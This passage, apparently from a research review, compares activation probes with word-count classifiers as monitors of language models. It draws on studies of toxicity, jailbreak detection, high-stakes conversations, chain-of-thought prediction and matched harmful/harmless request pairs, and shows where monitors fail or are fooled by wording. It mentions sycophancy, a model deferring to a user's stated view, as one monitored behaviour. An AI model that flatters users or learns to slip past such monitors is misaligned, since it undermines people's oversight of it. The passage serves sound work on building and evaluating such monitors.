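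Lee and Kondor attribute the gap on sentiment to negation and sarcasm. If a linear text classifier gives "not" a weight of −0.4 and "bad" a weight of −1.2, then "not bad" scores −1.6, lower than "bad" alone. A classifier that also counts adjacent pairs can give "not bad" a weight of +2.5, for a total of +0.9. Their classifier did count pairs, so it could have scored this phrase correctly. But "not at all bad" and "nothing here was bad" need their own corrections, and most such phrases are too rare to learn. Sarcasm is harder still, because "a wonderful way to waste two hours" contains mostly neutral or positive words. Toxic messages often contain words that rarely occur elsewhere, so adding up weights works much better for them.

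This comparison omits a fifth task, harmful content, because its test set shares vocabulary with the toxicity set. The original probe did worst on that task, with an AUC of 0.791. The overlap is a reason not to count the result as independent evidence, but a baseline would still have been informative, since a text classifier might have matched or beaten the probe.

The paper also claims that moved probes need fewer labels. On toxicity, the moved probe scored 0.952 with no labels for the new model, while TF-IDF scored 0.668 with 25 labels and 0.836 with 500. About 7.5% of the messages were toxic, so 500 labels included about 38 toxic examples. The comparison is uneven because the original probe also needed labels, and a text classifier trained on those labels can be used with any model, since it doesn't depend on activations. The fair figure for TF-IDF is therefore the 0.90 it reached with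 the full training set of about 5,000 labels. The moved probe still scores higher on toxicity, but the gap is about 0.05, compared with 0.28 when TF-IDF had 25 labels.

Lee and Kondor then made the test harder for word-count classifiers by removing every test message that contained any of the 50 single words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier. On toxicity, the TF-IDF classifier's AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the AUC of the probe that had been moved to Qwen-2.5-3B rose slightly, from 0.951 to 0.969. On sentiment, the TF-IDF classifier's AUC fell by 0.14 and the probe's by 0.02.

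This shows that the probe can detect toxicity without the most obvious words. But as with a probe-selected set, the result doesn't show which detector is better on ordinary messages, because the text classifier's weights determined which cases were removed.

The test could not be run on jailbreaking, because every jailbreak contained at least one of the 50 words. The paper takes this as a sign that the task is strongly lexical. That is plausible given the AUC of 0.98, but jailbreak prompts are often long, so some may contain one of the words by chance. Knowing what share of harmless messages contained one of the words would help separate the two explanations.

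Another version balanced the classes and chose positives and negatives with similar vocabulary. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell to 0.706 and the moved probe to 0.852. On jailbreaking, TF-IDF scored 0.828 and the moved probe scored 0.778, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.85. TF-IDF kept its lead on jailbreaking even after losing most of its easy cues, although that lead could be due to chance.

### High-stakes conversations from new sources

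McKenzie and colleagues made the comparison harder by training and testing on text from different sources. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 short training messages, some about situations that could lead to serious harm and others about everyday matters. The six evaluation sets included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and posts about mental health. The best text classifier they found combined TF-IDF weights with a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

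They report that it did "significantly worse" than their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and had a mean AUC of 0.916 over the six sets. A large gap is to be expected here, because a word classifier has no weight for words that never occur in the training messages and so can use little of a medical note full of unfamiliar drug names and diagnoses. The probe used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, which had already learned how those words relate to more familiar ones.

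The gap was probably wider because more than 3,000 of the 8,000 training messages were in French, German or Hindi. A word classifier has to learn each language separately, while a multilingual model may represent translations of the same word in similar ways.

The researchers had also used a word classifier to clean the training data. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers filtered out messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the answer. The filter left the text baseline with fewer easy cues, but it may also have helped the baseline, because a cue peculiar to GPT-4o's writing would have misled it on real conversations.

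The probe's advantage on new sources is useful because teams often have to deploy a detector before they have labels from real use. But the comparison doesn't show how well a text classifier would do with local labels. As few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes, and the same examples might have improved a text classifier even more, because it had more vocabulary to learn.

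A probe can beat word counts by a wide margin and still be misled by individual words. The attention probe flagged a hand-written message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When the researchers deleted "emergency", the probe no longer flagged it. The probe also did poorly on prompts that described unethical acts in ethical language, such as a request about "responsible money laundering".

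### Predicting behaviour from a chain of thought

Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks from chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Most of the tasks use Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. One task is to predict whether the model will stop reasoning soon, and another is to tell whether a user's stated view changed its answer. They compared probes and TF-IDF with monitors made by prompting GPT-5.2, some with a handful of examples. They tested every method out of distribution, on a different kind of problem from the one used to train or tune it.

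Trained methods, either a probe or TF-IDF, beat the GPT-5.2 monitors on six of the nine tasks. The researchers don't claim that trained methods are better monitors in general, because these methods learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, whereas a prompted monitor needs only a description of the new behaviour.

The main measure is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A coin toss scores 0.25, and a detector that flags everything scores zero. Unlike AUC, this measure depends on the threshold. When predicting whether reasoning was about to end, the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave scores from 0 to 100 flagged 93% of out-of-distribution cases, although only half were positive. They did worse than a coin toss on the main measure, while every probe had an AUC above 0.90.

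To label cases for that task, the researchers cut off a chain of thought partway and had the model continue it 50 times. A case was positive if the reasoning ended between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the 50 runs, and negative if the reasoning continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded all other cases.

Discarding these ambiguous cases makes the labels far more reliable, but it also makes the task easier. Suppose a third of cases always stop, a third never do and a third stop half the time. With labels from a single continuation, even a detector that gave the exact probability of stopping for each case would have an AUC of only 0.944, because chance decides the labels in the middle group. Without that group, its AUC would be 1. Discarding ambiguous cases is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't show how well they would score in use, where such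 cases still occur.

The results for TF-IDF vary widely between tasks. In one task, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was always correct, and the detector had to tell whether the model had simply deferred to the professor. When the hint could be wrong, monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking the answer. The table uses the threshold-based measure.

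| Detector | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the attention probe on familiar questions but far lower on new ones, which involved everyday physical tasks. On sycophancy the pattern reversed. The detectors were trained on moral dilemmas from Reddit, where a linear probe scored 0.809, and then tested on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. The probes and monitors fell to chance, and TF-IDF lost the least. The AUCs fell less than these scores, so much of the drop came from thresholds that no longer suited the new data.

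TF-IDF did no better than chance at spotting an answer that the model rarely gives. It scored 0.246 in distribution and 0.241 out of distribution, both slightly below the 0.25 of a coin toss. Keeping 98% of its score out of distribution is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Small test sets make many of these rankings uncertain. The test for the end of reasoning had only 58 cases. The out-of-distribution test for the professor's hint had 1,196 chains of thought, but they came from just 20 questions. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.3, those 1,196 carry about as much information as 64 independent cases. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole questions. The tuning was also uneven, since each probe got 50 trials with different combinations of settings, while the search for TF-IDF varied only the strength of the penalty on large weights.

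On the sycophancy task, the model was more uncertain when it followed the user, and a baseline that measured only this uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.83 out of distribution. A probe that scored well on this task might therefore be detecting uncertainty rather than deference. Beating a text classifier would not rule this out, so researchers sometimes need baselines for things other than wording.

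### Length as a shortcut and as a signal

A long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end than a short one, so length alone could predict when reasoning will stop. Ivanova and colleagues wanted detectors to find something other than length, so they sorted the test cases into 500-token length buckets and put equal numbers of positives and negatives in each.

This limits how well length can do without removing it completely, because positives could still be longer than negatives within a bucket. If $q$ is the chance that a random positive and a random negative fall in the same bucket, the highest AUC that length can reach is

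$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Pairs from different buckets are ranked correctly half the time, because both classes are spread over the buckets in the same way. With ten equally full buckets, $q$ is 0.1 and the limit is 0.55. If nearly all the cases fell in one bucket, the limit would be close to 1 and the balancing would achieve very little.

Baez and colleagues used a weaker control. They removed the longest and shortest conversations until the two classes had the same average length, so the spread of lengths could still differ. They also balanced the length of the whole conversation, but their text classifier received only the reply. Reporting the AUC of length alone on the finished dataset would have shown whether these gaps mattered.

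Whether researchers should remove length depends on what they want to know. If they claim that a probe detects a model's intention to stop, length is a confound, because the probe could succeed by tracking the number of tokens so far. If they only want to predict when reasoning will end, perhaps to manage computing costs, length is valid evidence, and removing it would make the detector worse with no benefit.

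Length is a poor signal, even for practical use, when its correlation with the behaviour comes from how the dataset was built. If one model wrote all the failures and a wordier model wrote everything else, shorter responses would predict failure in the test but not in deployment.

Even when length is truly linked to failure, a length-based detector can also miss more failures if responses become shorter. Suppose failures average 300 words and other responses 240, both with a standard deviation of 100. Length has an AUC of 0.66, and flagging everything over 270 words catches 62% of failures. If the developer then shortens every response by 60 words, the AUC stays at 0.66 but the same threshold catches only 38%. A team that relies on length needs to check its threshold regularly.

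In one task, the detector receives a complete chain of thought and has to classify it as longer or shorter than the model's average for that prompt. A 900-word chain might be long for simple arithmetic and short for a hard proof, so the word count helps only if the detector can estimate the usual length for that question. The researchers paired long and short cases with similar word counts, which left an average gap of 2.4% in the main test set. The GPT-5.2 monitors generally did better than TF-IDF and most of the probes, probably because they could estimate how much reasoning a question needs. Only the attention probe did about as well as the stronger monitors.

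In ordinary failure data, a team can easily check the effect of length by comparing the detectors within narrow bands of length. If a probe's AUC is 0.85 overall and 0.84 within bands, length explains very little of its success, but if the AUC falls to 0.60 within bands, length explains most of it. The team can then add length as a feature in the text classifier to test whether the probe outperforms wording and length combined.

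### When the text classifier comes close

The text classifier did best when each class had its own vocabulary and the training and test data came from the same source. Jailbreak prompts and Gemma's capitulations to pushback met both conditions, and the text classifier scored within 0.02 of the probe on each. The sentiment data also came from a single source, but the same words appear in praise and criticism, and the gap was 0.14. For high-stakes conversations, the training and test data came from different sources, and the text classifier fell well behind the probe.

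The sentiment results suggest that the activations capture how words combine, but the results on high-stakes conversations may show only that the activations capture when an unfamiliar word means much the same as a familiar one. That is useful to a team with few labels, but word embeddings, which represent related words by similar lists of numbers, might provide some of the same benefit without access to the monitored model.

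The name of a failure mode is a poor guide to which result to expect. Word counts detected sycophancy nearly perfectly in Gemma's trimmed replies, while most detectors of sycophancy in Qwen's reasoning did well on moral dilemmas and much worse on sarcasm. A team can test its own data by fitting a TF-IDF classifier twice, once with a random split and once with a whole source of text held out. If both scores are high, a probe has little room to improve on them, and the team may need matched pairs to measure what it adds. If only the random-split score is high, the held-out source is the better place to compare the classifier with a probe.

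## What audits of datasets show about the lexical floor

A probe can beat a text classifier by only a small margin when the wording predicts the labels almost perfectly. Before training a probe, researchers can check for this by measuring the lexical floor, the best score that any lexical baseline reaches on the dataset. A probe must exceed this floor to show that it adds something.

### Why a high floor leaves little to find

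For a probe to add something to the wording, $I(A;Y\mid S)$ must be above zero, where $A$ stands for the activations, $Y$ for the label and $S$ for the surface of the text. Writing $H$ for uncertainty in bits,

$$I(A;Y\mid S)=H(Y\mid S)-H(Y\mid S,A)\le H(Y\mid S).$$

Activations can't remove more uncertainty about the labels than the wording leaves. Evenly split labels start with one bit of uncertainty. If a text classifier labels 98% of cases correctly, at most 0.14 bits remain. If the best possible text classifier is right only 70% of the time, as many as 0.88 bits may remain. A dataset close to the 98% case is lexically solvable, meaning that its wording predicts the labels too well for the dataset to show what a probe adds.

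The formula depends on what counts as surface. $S$ has to be a summary that leaves out some of the text, because anyone with the complete text and the model could recompute the activations, which would make the quantity zero on every dataset. Sadhu and colleagues include vocabulary, sentiment and length. Including word order as well would make the test harder, and a better text classifier can always raise a measured floor.

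A high lexical floor limits what a dataset can prove, but the probe may still be useful. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a framework for testing whether internal signals lead to better decisions, describes the opposite risk, that a probe repeats information already visible in the prompt or output. Such a probe is redundant because it requires access to the model without improving the decision.

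### An audit of fourteen benchmarks

Sadhu and colleagues measured the lexical floor on seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules and seven for harmful content. They called a benchmark degenerate if the floor was high and their probe did not significantly exceed it. The table gives AUCs for the compliance benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Lexical floor | Probe | Verdict |
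|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Verdict told in the text | 0.982 | 0.784 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.957 | 0.943 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | Rule text | Above 0.90 | 0.871 | Degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | Enforcement records | 0.896 | 0.952 | Degenerate |
| CompliBench | Verdict told in the text, and metadata | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | Moderation labels | 0.802 | 0.832 | Clean |
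| IFEval | A program that checks the response | 0.574 | 0.628 | Clean |

OmniCompliance, the main dataset of Sadhu and colleagues, contains regulatory cases from 20 domains. Each case has a rule, a scenario and a field that states the outcome, such as a fine of 725,000 euros. This field leaks the label, but when the researchers deleted it and refitted the probe, the mean AUC only fell from 0.968 to 0.952. The scenarios also revealed the label, presumably because people describe a case differently once they know that it ended in a fine. The researchers' explanation is that if someone chooses the label before writing the text, the label affects which words they use.

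The other benchmarks are solvable for different reasons. In SafePyramid, a classifier that read only the rule scored above 0.90, while one that read only the conversation scored exactly 0.500, so the label depended largely on which rule the benchmark asked about. In AIReg-Bench, human experts labelled 120 documents, but the compliant and non-compliant documents differed in style, which made them easy to tell apart however careful the labelling. In CompliBench, 823 of the 830 violating turns carried a telltale instruction in their metadata, and the floor was still 0.879 after the researchers excluded it.

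DynaBench shows that the floor also depends on which data the text classifier is fitted on. The AUC of 0.982 comes from cross-validation within the test set, where the classifier's F1 score was 0.88. When the researchers fitted the same kind of classifier on the benchmark's published training data, its F1 on the test set fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, which is near chance. The shortcut therefore exists only in the test set. It would inflate the score of any detector fitted on part of that set, but a detector fitted on the published training data couldn't have learned it from that data.

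IFEval tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, such as those about format, and a program assigns the labels. Sadhu and colleagues attribute its low floor to this mechanical labelling. That is plausible, since the program applies the same rules however a case was described, but one benchmark is weak evidence. The floor may also be too low. The 0.574 comes from TF-IDF, and the probe did not beat a simple baseline that counts features of the response's form in any of the seven categories of instruction. Counting bullet points, for example, directly checks whether a response followed an instruction to use three.

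On FlexBench, the other clean benchmark, the probe's small lead was within the margin of error and disappeared under a looser definition of a violation. So neither of the compliance benchmarks where a probe could show an advantage gives clear evidence that this probe adds anything.

The paper concludes that the probe's apparent advantage is largest on the compliance benchmarks that are least able to test it. The table supports this only weakly. The probe led by 0.056 on OmniCompliance, but by almost as much on IFEval, and it trailed on the other three degenerate benchmarks.

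The harmful-content benchmarks were somewhat better tests. Their floors ranged from 0.766 to 0.903, and Sadhu and colleagues judged two of the seven degenerate. On WildGuard, the probe scored 0.918 against a floor of 0.826, its largest lead in the audit. On Aegis 1.0, it scored 0.752, below the floor of 0.811. Both benchmarks counted as clean, so a clean verdict means only that a probe has room to score above the floor.

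### How an average hides the floor

Sadhu and colleagues' probe and TF-IDF both averaged 0.728 over eleven held-out datasets, but their scores on individual datasets differed by about 0.10 on average. The probe scored higher on five datasets, by a total of 0.537, and TF-IDF scored higher on the other six, by a total of 0.535.

The tie depends on which datasets are included. The probe would lead by 0.03 without TRIDENT-law, a set of legal questions, and TF-IDF would lead by about the same amount without OmniCompliance.

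TF-IDF performed best on all three TRIDENT sets, which cover finance, law and medicine. When the researchers held one out, the other two stayed in the training data, so the classifier could learn wording that all three share. No training set resembled OmniCompliance as closely, and the classifier scored near chance on it. This suggests that TF-IDF needs training text that closely resembles the test text.

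The probe also benefited from related data, though less narrowly. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted it only on compliance data, its mean AUC on the harmful-content sets was 0.552. When they fitted it only on harmful-content data, its mean AUC on the compliance sets was 0.476. A team that expects new kinds of text should look at results on the held-out datasets most like its own rather than the overall mean.

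### A test fixed in advance

Sadhu and colleagues also committed to a pass mark before running any experiment. The probe had to beat each domain's best trivial baseline in at least 12 of the 20 OmniCompliance domains, and its lead in each of those domains had to be statistically significant after correcting for 20 comparisons.

The probe passed in 11 domains and failed in nine. Its mean AUC was 0.952, compared with a mean of 0.925 for the best baseline in each domain. All 11 passes came from domains with the largest test sets. Of the nine failures, three had very small test sets and two had baselines at 0.98 or higher, which the probe could hardly exceed. But two others had full-sized test sets and baselines low enough to beat. On cases under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the probe scored 0.863 and the best baseline 0.862.

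An earlier calculation had given 13 passes instead of 11, because a filter on file names had accidentally dropped the strongest baseline and a rounding error had let one domain pass. That domain's corrected p-value was exactly 0.05, which fails, but the computer stored it as slightly less. Without a fixed pass mark of 12, few readers would have cared about the difference. The mark is arbitrary, and a probe that passes 11 domains is not much worse than one that passes 12, but setting it in advance meant that the researchers could not lower it afterwards.

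A sentiment direction was the strongest baseline in 14 domains, and TF-IDF was the strongest in the other six. The researchers had fitted the direction on SST-2, a set of film reviews with no compliance cases, but its mean AUC was 0.914, compared with 0.896 for TF-IDF. Scenarios that describe violations evidently sound negative, as bad reviews do.

This baseline uses the model's activations, so it isn't lexical in the sense of using only the text. The pool included a text-only measure of sentiment, the word-list scorer VADER, but it was not the strongest baseline in any domain. The film-review direction probably captures tone that depends on how words combine, which is where Lee and Kondor found the largest gap between a probe and TF-IDF.

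Whether the sentiment direction belongs in the comparison depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that activations carry more information than the wording, the comparison should exclude it, because its success would also support the claim. The probe had a higher AUC than TF-IDF alone in 18 of the 20 domains, with a mean lead of 0.056. The sentiment direction is the right control for the claim that the probe detects rule-breaking and not just a negative tone, and the probe's lead over it is small. The pre-registered test combines the two questions, and its result is easier to interpret as an answer to the second.

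The test was also strict because it used the best of seven baselines in each domain, which favours baselines that scored well there by chance. This raised the mean from 0.914 for the sentiment direction alone to 0.925, although some of that increase must reflect real differences between domains.

The researchers also used linear regression to remove the effects of vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy (a measure of unpredictability) from the probe's scores. The remaining signal had an AUC of 0.771. This is evidence that the activations carry information beyond those features, but linear regression removes only linear relationships. If the probe responded more strongly to two words together than the sum of its responses to each word alone, some of that extra response would remain in the scores.

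### What random directions score

The 0.771 also needs a baseline higher than 0.5. Sadhu and colleagues took 200 random directions in activation space and, as with the probe, tried each at 17 layers on validation data and kept the best layer. They call the result a selection null. On OmniCompliance, the random directions averaged 0.714 on test cases not used in the search. For the score with surface features removed, the null was 0.587.

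A direction chosen at random can score this well because the two classes differ in many ways inside the model. Almost any direction picks up a little of that difference, with either the right or the wrong sign. If a random direction's AUC varied across layers around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the layers were independent, the best of 17 would average about 0.71. Choosing the best layer on validation data finds one where the direction has the right sign by chance, and it keeps that sign on new cases.

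Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the AUC further, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this by using separate data to fit the direction, choose the layer, set the threshold and test the result.

More data reduces the role of luck, but it does not bring the scores of random directions down to 0.5. In experiments on film reviews, random directions still scored 0.586 with 2,000 pairs, and a curve that levelled off fitted the results far better than one that kept falling towards 0.5. This supports the view that random directions contain real information about the labels.

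The paper says that absolute probe scores are therefore inflated. That is too strong for a probe tested on held-out data, because its AUC of 0.952 is a fair estimate of how well it ranks similar cases. But under the null, an unfitted direction achieves much of the improvement from 0.5 to 0.952, so a high AUC is weak evidence that the researchers have found the model's representation of compliance.

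The probe's AUC is 0.238 above its null, and the AUC for TF-IDF, which involved no search over layers, is 0.396 above 0.5. Sadhu and colleagues warn that these margins start from different reference points, so the larger one does not show which method is better. A team choosing between the detectors should compare their AUCs on the same new cases.

### When the floor is in the line breaks

TF-IDF can miss an easy cue, which makes the measured floor too low. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) audited ten datasets of scientific documents used to test whether detectors can tell human writing from a language model's. On the three that contain arXiv abstracts, four formatting features alone reached AUCs of 0.943 to 0.997. The features were the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

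The cause was how people had collected the texts. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, typically at 76 characters, while the generated ones had no line breaks. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.0% of the generated ones. Checking for a double space alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.99, by the formula for a present-or-absent feature. The AUC is high because nearly every human text had the feature, whereas a feature that is rare in both classes would separate them poorly.

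Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the text by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces and making quotation marks and dashes uniform, which made the four features useless. A broader classifier used 27 surface features, none of which identified particular words, and its F1 score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on the three sets.

A TF-IDF classifier scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on the three sets both before and after normalising. The scores could not have changed, because the classifier's software already discarded spacing and punctuation when it split the text into words. The result shows that the words carry their own signal, but it is not separate evidence that the signal survives cleaning.

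The same property makes TF-IDF a poor floor on the original text. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a detector, scored at least 0.995 on the three sets. These detectors seem to have relied on the formatting difference, but a reader who knew only the TF-IDF score might have credited their higher scores to a deeper understanding of the text. When the researchers tested them on four sets without the formatting difference, the mean score fell to 0.333, which is what a detector gets by giving every document the same label. Normalising the training text raised it to 0.652.

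A second model, DeBERTa, could not use the line breaks because its tokenizer discards them, and it scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the same three sets. A probe also depends on its model's tokenizer, so two probes can score differently on such a dataset for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A team should therefore include formatting counts in its floor, or normalise the text before computing activations and word counts.

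Some datasets are poor tests even after their formatting is cleaned. Two of the collections, GPABench2 and CHEAT, had almost no formatting difference, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55 for the four features, but TF-IDF scored at least 0.99. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this to a real difference in style between people and models. A detector of machine writing can legitimately use that difference, but with TF-IDF already scoring so high, these datasets can't show that activations add anything.

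They also tested whether detectors trained on easily solved datasets do worse on other datasets. Across the ten datasets, the 27-feature classifier's score had a correlation of only −0.16 with the detectors' loss in performance on other datasets. Ten datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector trained on a lexically solvable dataset must fail in use.

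### Setting a limit on the floor

A team can decide in advance how high a lexical floor it will accept. One researcher did this in a study, posted on an online forum, that tried to detect the reasoning a model uses to take an action only rarely. For example, the model might turn letters into numbers and act only if the total falls below a threshold. The researcher wrote 25 pairs of prompts and decided to reject the dataset if a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and ignores order, scored above 0.75 on the prompts alone. The classifier scored 0.90, largely because of task words such as "hex" and "ascii". The researcher disclosed this result but continued with the study.

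The probe scored 0.94 overall, 0.97 on coding tasks and 0.83 on email tasks. The text classifier scored 0.90 overall, so the probe's lead is 0.04. With 25 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the text score alone is about 0.05, so the probe's score is weaker evidence of an internal signal than it would look without the text classifier. The probe's email score is below 0.90, but the text classifier's score covers both coding and email tasks, so a fair comparison would need a text score for email alone.

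The comparison also gave the probe more information than the text classifier. The classifier received only the prompts, which told the model to narrate its procedure, while the probe used activations from the model's responses. A text classifier given the responses might have matched the probe. The study therefore shows that a probe can recognise the procedure when the model describes it, but leaves open whether the activations add information beyond the text. Continuing past the limit was reasonable for exploring the idea, but the dataset could no longer test the claim the limit was meant to protect.

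A limit of 0.75 is strict. Of the fourteen benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues audited, only IFEval would have met it. The limit would have excluded WildGuard, where the probe had its clearest lead. A team could reasonably set a higher limit if it expects a large effect and has enough test cases to measure the remaining gap. It is more important that the team choose the limit before seeing the floor and say what it will do if the dataset fails, such as rewrite the prompts or drop the claim about activations.

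Rebuilding the dataset is often the better choice. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied how probes improve with more labels and larger models. They found that on many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone, and that on some of them a probe was already near its ceiling with 32 labelled examples. Such datasets can't distinguish a good probe from a better one, so Wu and Wei built six new ones from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Pairing can lower the lexical floor a great deal. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, TF-IDF classifiers scored 0.976 to 0.987 on broad data and 0.535 to 0.567 on matched pairs.

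## Experiments that hold the wording nearly constant

A matched pair consists of two texts that are close in topic and wording but have opposite labels. For example, "write an email that tricks staff into sharing their passwords" is a harmful request, while "write a lesson about emails that trick staff into sharing their passwords" is a legitimate one. Both mention emails, tricks and passwords, so a detector that relies on topical vocabulary should do no better than chance on a test that contains only such pairs. If a probe still tends to rank the harmful requests higher, that is evidence that it detects something more than topical vocabulary.

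The wording can't be completely constant, however, because the label depends on what the request asks for, and only its words convey that. A classifier trained on many pairs like this one could learn that "lesson" usually marks a harmless request.

### Pairs of requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* tests probes on 450 matched pairs of requests. Language models drafted the pairs, and the author, Dominik Schwarz, reviewed every one by hand. In each pair, one request is for something that would help cause harm, and the other is for legitimate work on the same topic, such as moderation, research or authorised defence. The main test uses 70 of the pairs, and the other 380 are used for further checks.

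Schwarz trained the first set of detectors on broad data: 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench dataset and 100 harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. The probes were difference-of-means directions in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One TF-IDF classifier used words and word pairs, and another used short character sequences. The broad test compared 320 new AdvBench requests with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

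| Trained on broad data | AUC, broad test | AUC, 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| TF-IDF, words | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| TF-IDF, characters | 0.987 | 0.567 |

Word counts were enough to do well on the broad test, so the probes could lead by only 0.01 to 0.02. On the matched pairs, the probes lead by at least 0.13. This is good evidence that they generalise from 200 requests to new ones better than word counts do. It is weaker evidence that they detect harmful intent, because they may only handle unfamiliar words better, as the probes for high-stakes conversations probably did.

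### Good order within pairs, but no usable threshold

The probes usually scored a harmful request above its own harmless partner. They did so in 58 of the 70 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of the five models, and in 65 for the best three. But a monitor receives one request at a time and has no partner to compare it with. Suppose a probe gives three pairs these scores:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
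|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Fraud | 6 | 5 |
| Harassment | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but the AUC is only 0.67, because the harmless malware request scores higher than the harmful requests in the other two pairs. A threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also blocks two of the three harmless ones. The topic shifts both scores in a pair by more than the difference between them.

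Something similar seems to happen with real scores. Llama's probe ordered 83% of the original pairs correctly, but 71% after Schwarz re-paired the harmful requests at random with harmless ones from the same category.

For blocking, Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the broad data. On the 70 matched pairs, the Llama probe caught every harmful request but also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones. At the same threshold it blocked none of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, so a team that tested only on XSTest would have missed the problem. Across the five models, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs and at most 1.2% of those in XSTest.

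Choosing a new threshold on some of the matched pairs and testing it on the rest helped, but not enough. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Logistic probes and two kinds of nonlinear probe, fitted to the same broad data, had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The logistic probes ranked the requests somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.799 to 0.893, so part of the original weakness came from the difference-of-means method.

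### What changed when the text classifiers trained on matched pairs

The text classifiers scored much higher when Schwarz trained them on matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. On the main set, the word classifier's AUC rose from 0.535 to 0.955. Across all four sets of pairs, the text-only detectors scored 0.865 to 0.955. They included a classifier trained on embeddings from MiniLM, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers.

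The improvement came from the relevance of the matched pairs, which contained words that distinguish causing harm from studying or preventing it. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because with five folds each classifier for the main set would have trained on about 112 requests, compared with 200 in the broad data.

| Training data | TF-IDF on the 70 pairs | Probes on the 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|
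| Broad data | 0.535–0.567 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Other matched pairs | 0.954–0.955 | 0.980–0.995 |

The second row shows that word frequencies can express the difference between a harmful request and a legitimate one, although the first row alone might suggest otherwise. Both rows use the same kind of TF-IDF features, and only the training data differs. When both the TF-IDF classifier and the probe train on matched pairs, the gap between them is about 0.04 at most. It is more than 0.40 when the TF-IDF classifier trains on broad data instead, so that larger gap can't all be credited to activations.

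The second row also shows that the activations contained the distinction. The probes trained on broad data failed because they couldn't learn from that data which differences between requests mattered. The comparison between rows is imperfect for probes, though, because the matched-pair probes covered only three of the five models and used different classifiers and tokens.

Schwarz also tested whether activations improve predictions once a text classifier's predictions are available. On the main set, the change in AUC was slightly negative for all three models, between −0.005 and −0.002, and every confidence interval included zero. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because a combined model that could use a probe with an AUC of at least 0.980 should beat a text classifier at 0.955. The paper doesn't specify which two models each difference compares. The probes could raise the text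 classifier's AUC by at most 0.045, so a test on 70 pairs could easily miss a real improvement.

The probes also improved without matched labels. Schwarz fitted two more elaborate kinds of probe to 3,008 hand-reviewed requests in 43 categories, with no requests from the matched pairs. These probes scored 0.943 to 0.974 on the main set. With thresholds from the same collection, they caught 61 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and blocked 9 to 18 of the harmless ones. On the other sets, one of the probes caught as few as 56% of harmful requests. The training data, the fitting method and the choice of tokens all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same 3,008 requests would show how much of the improvement came from the data.

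### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

Matched pairs still contain some words that predict the label. A crossed design removes these clues by using every text once with each label. Sadhu and colleagues built one for their compliance audit after a simpler design proved too easy.

The simpler design had 208 pairs in which only the rule changed, from permissive to prohibitive, while the scenario stayed the same. Two probes fitted to these pairs on Llama-3.2-1B reached AUCs of 0.874 and 0.887. But every prohibitive rule made its scenario a violation, so a probe could succeed by detecting prohibitive rules without using the scenario.

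The crossed benchmark has 200 sets, each combining two rules with two scenarios to make four cases. In one set, a bank may make simplified checks on a dormant account if the account's balance is below a limit. The first rule sets the limit at $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and the second swaps them. Both scenarios describe a dormant account holding $2,500.

| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
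|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. A detector has to find the type of account in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule and compare it with $2,500.

A classifier that adds up word weights can't do this. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the total weights of the words in the two rules, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the totals for the two scenarios. The violations score $r_1+s_1$ and $r_2+s_2$, and the compliant cases score $r_1+s_2$ and $r_2+s_1$. Whatever the weights,

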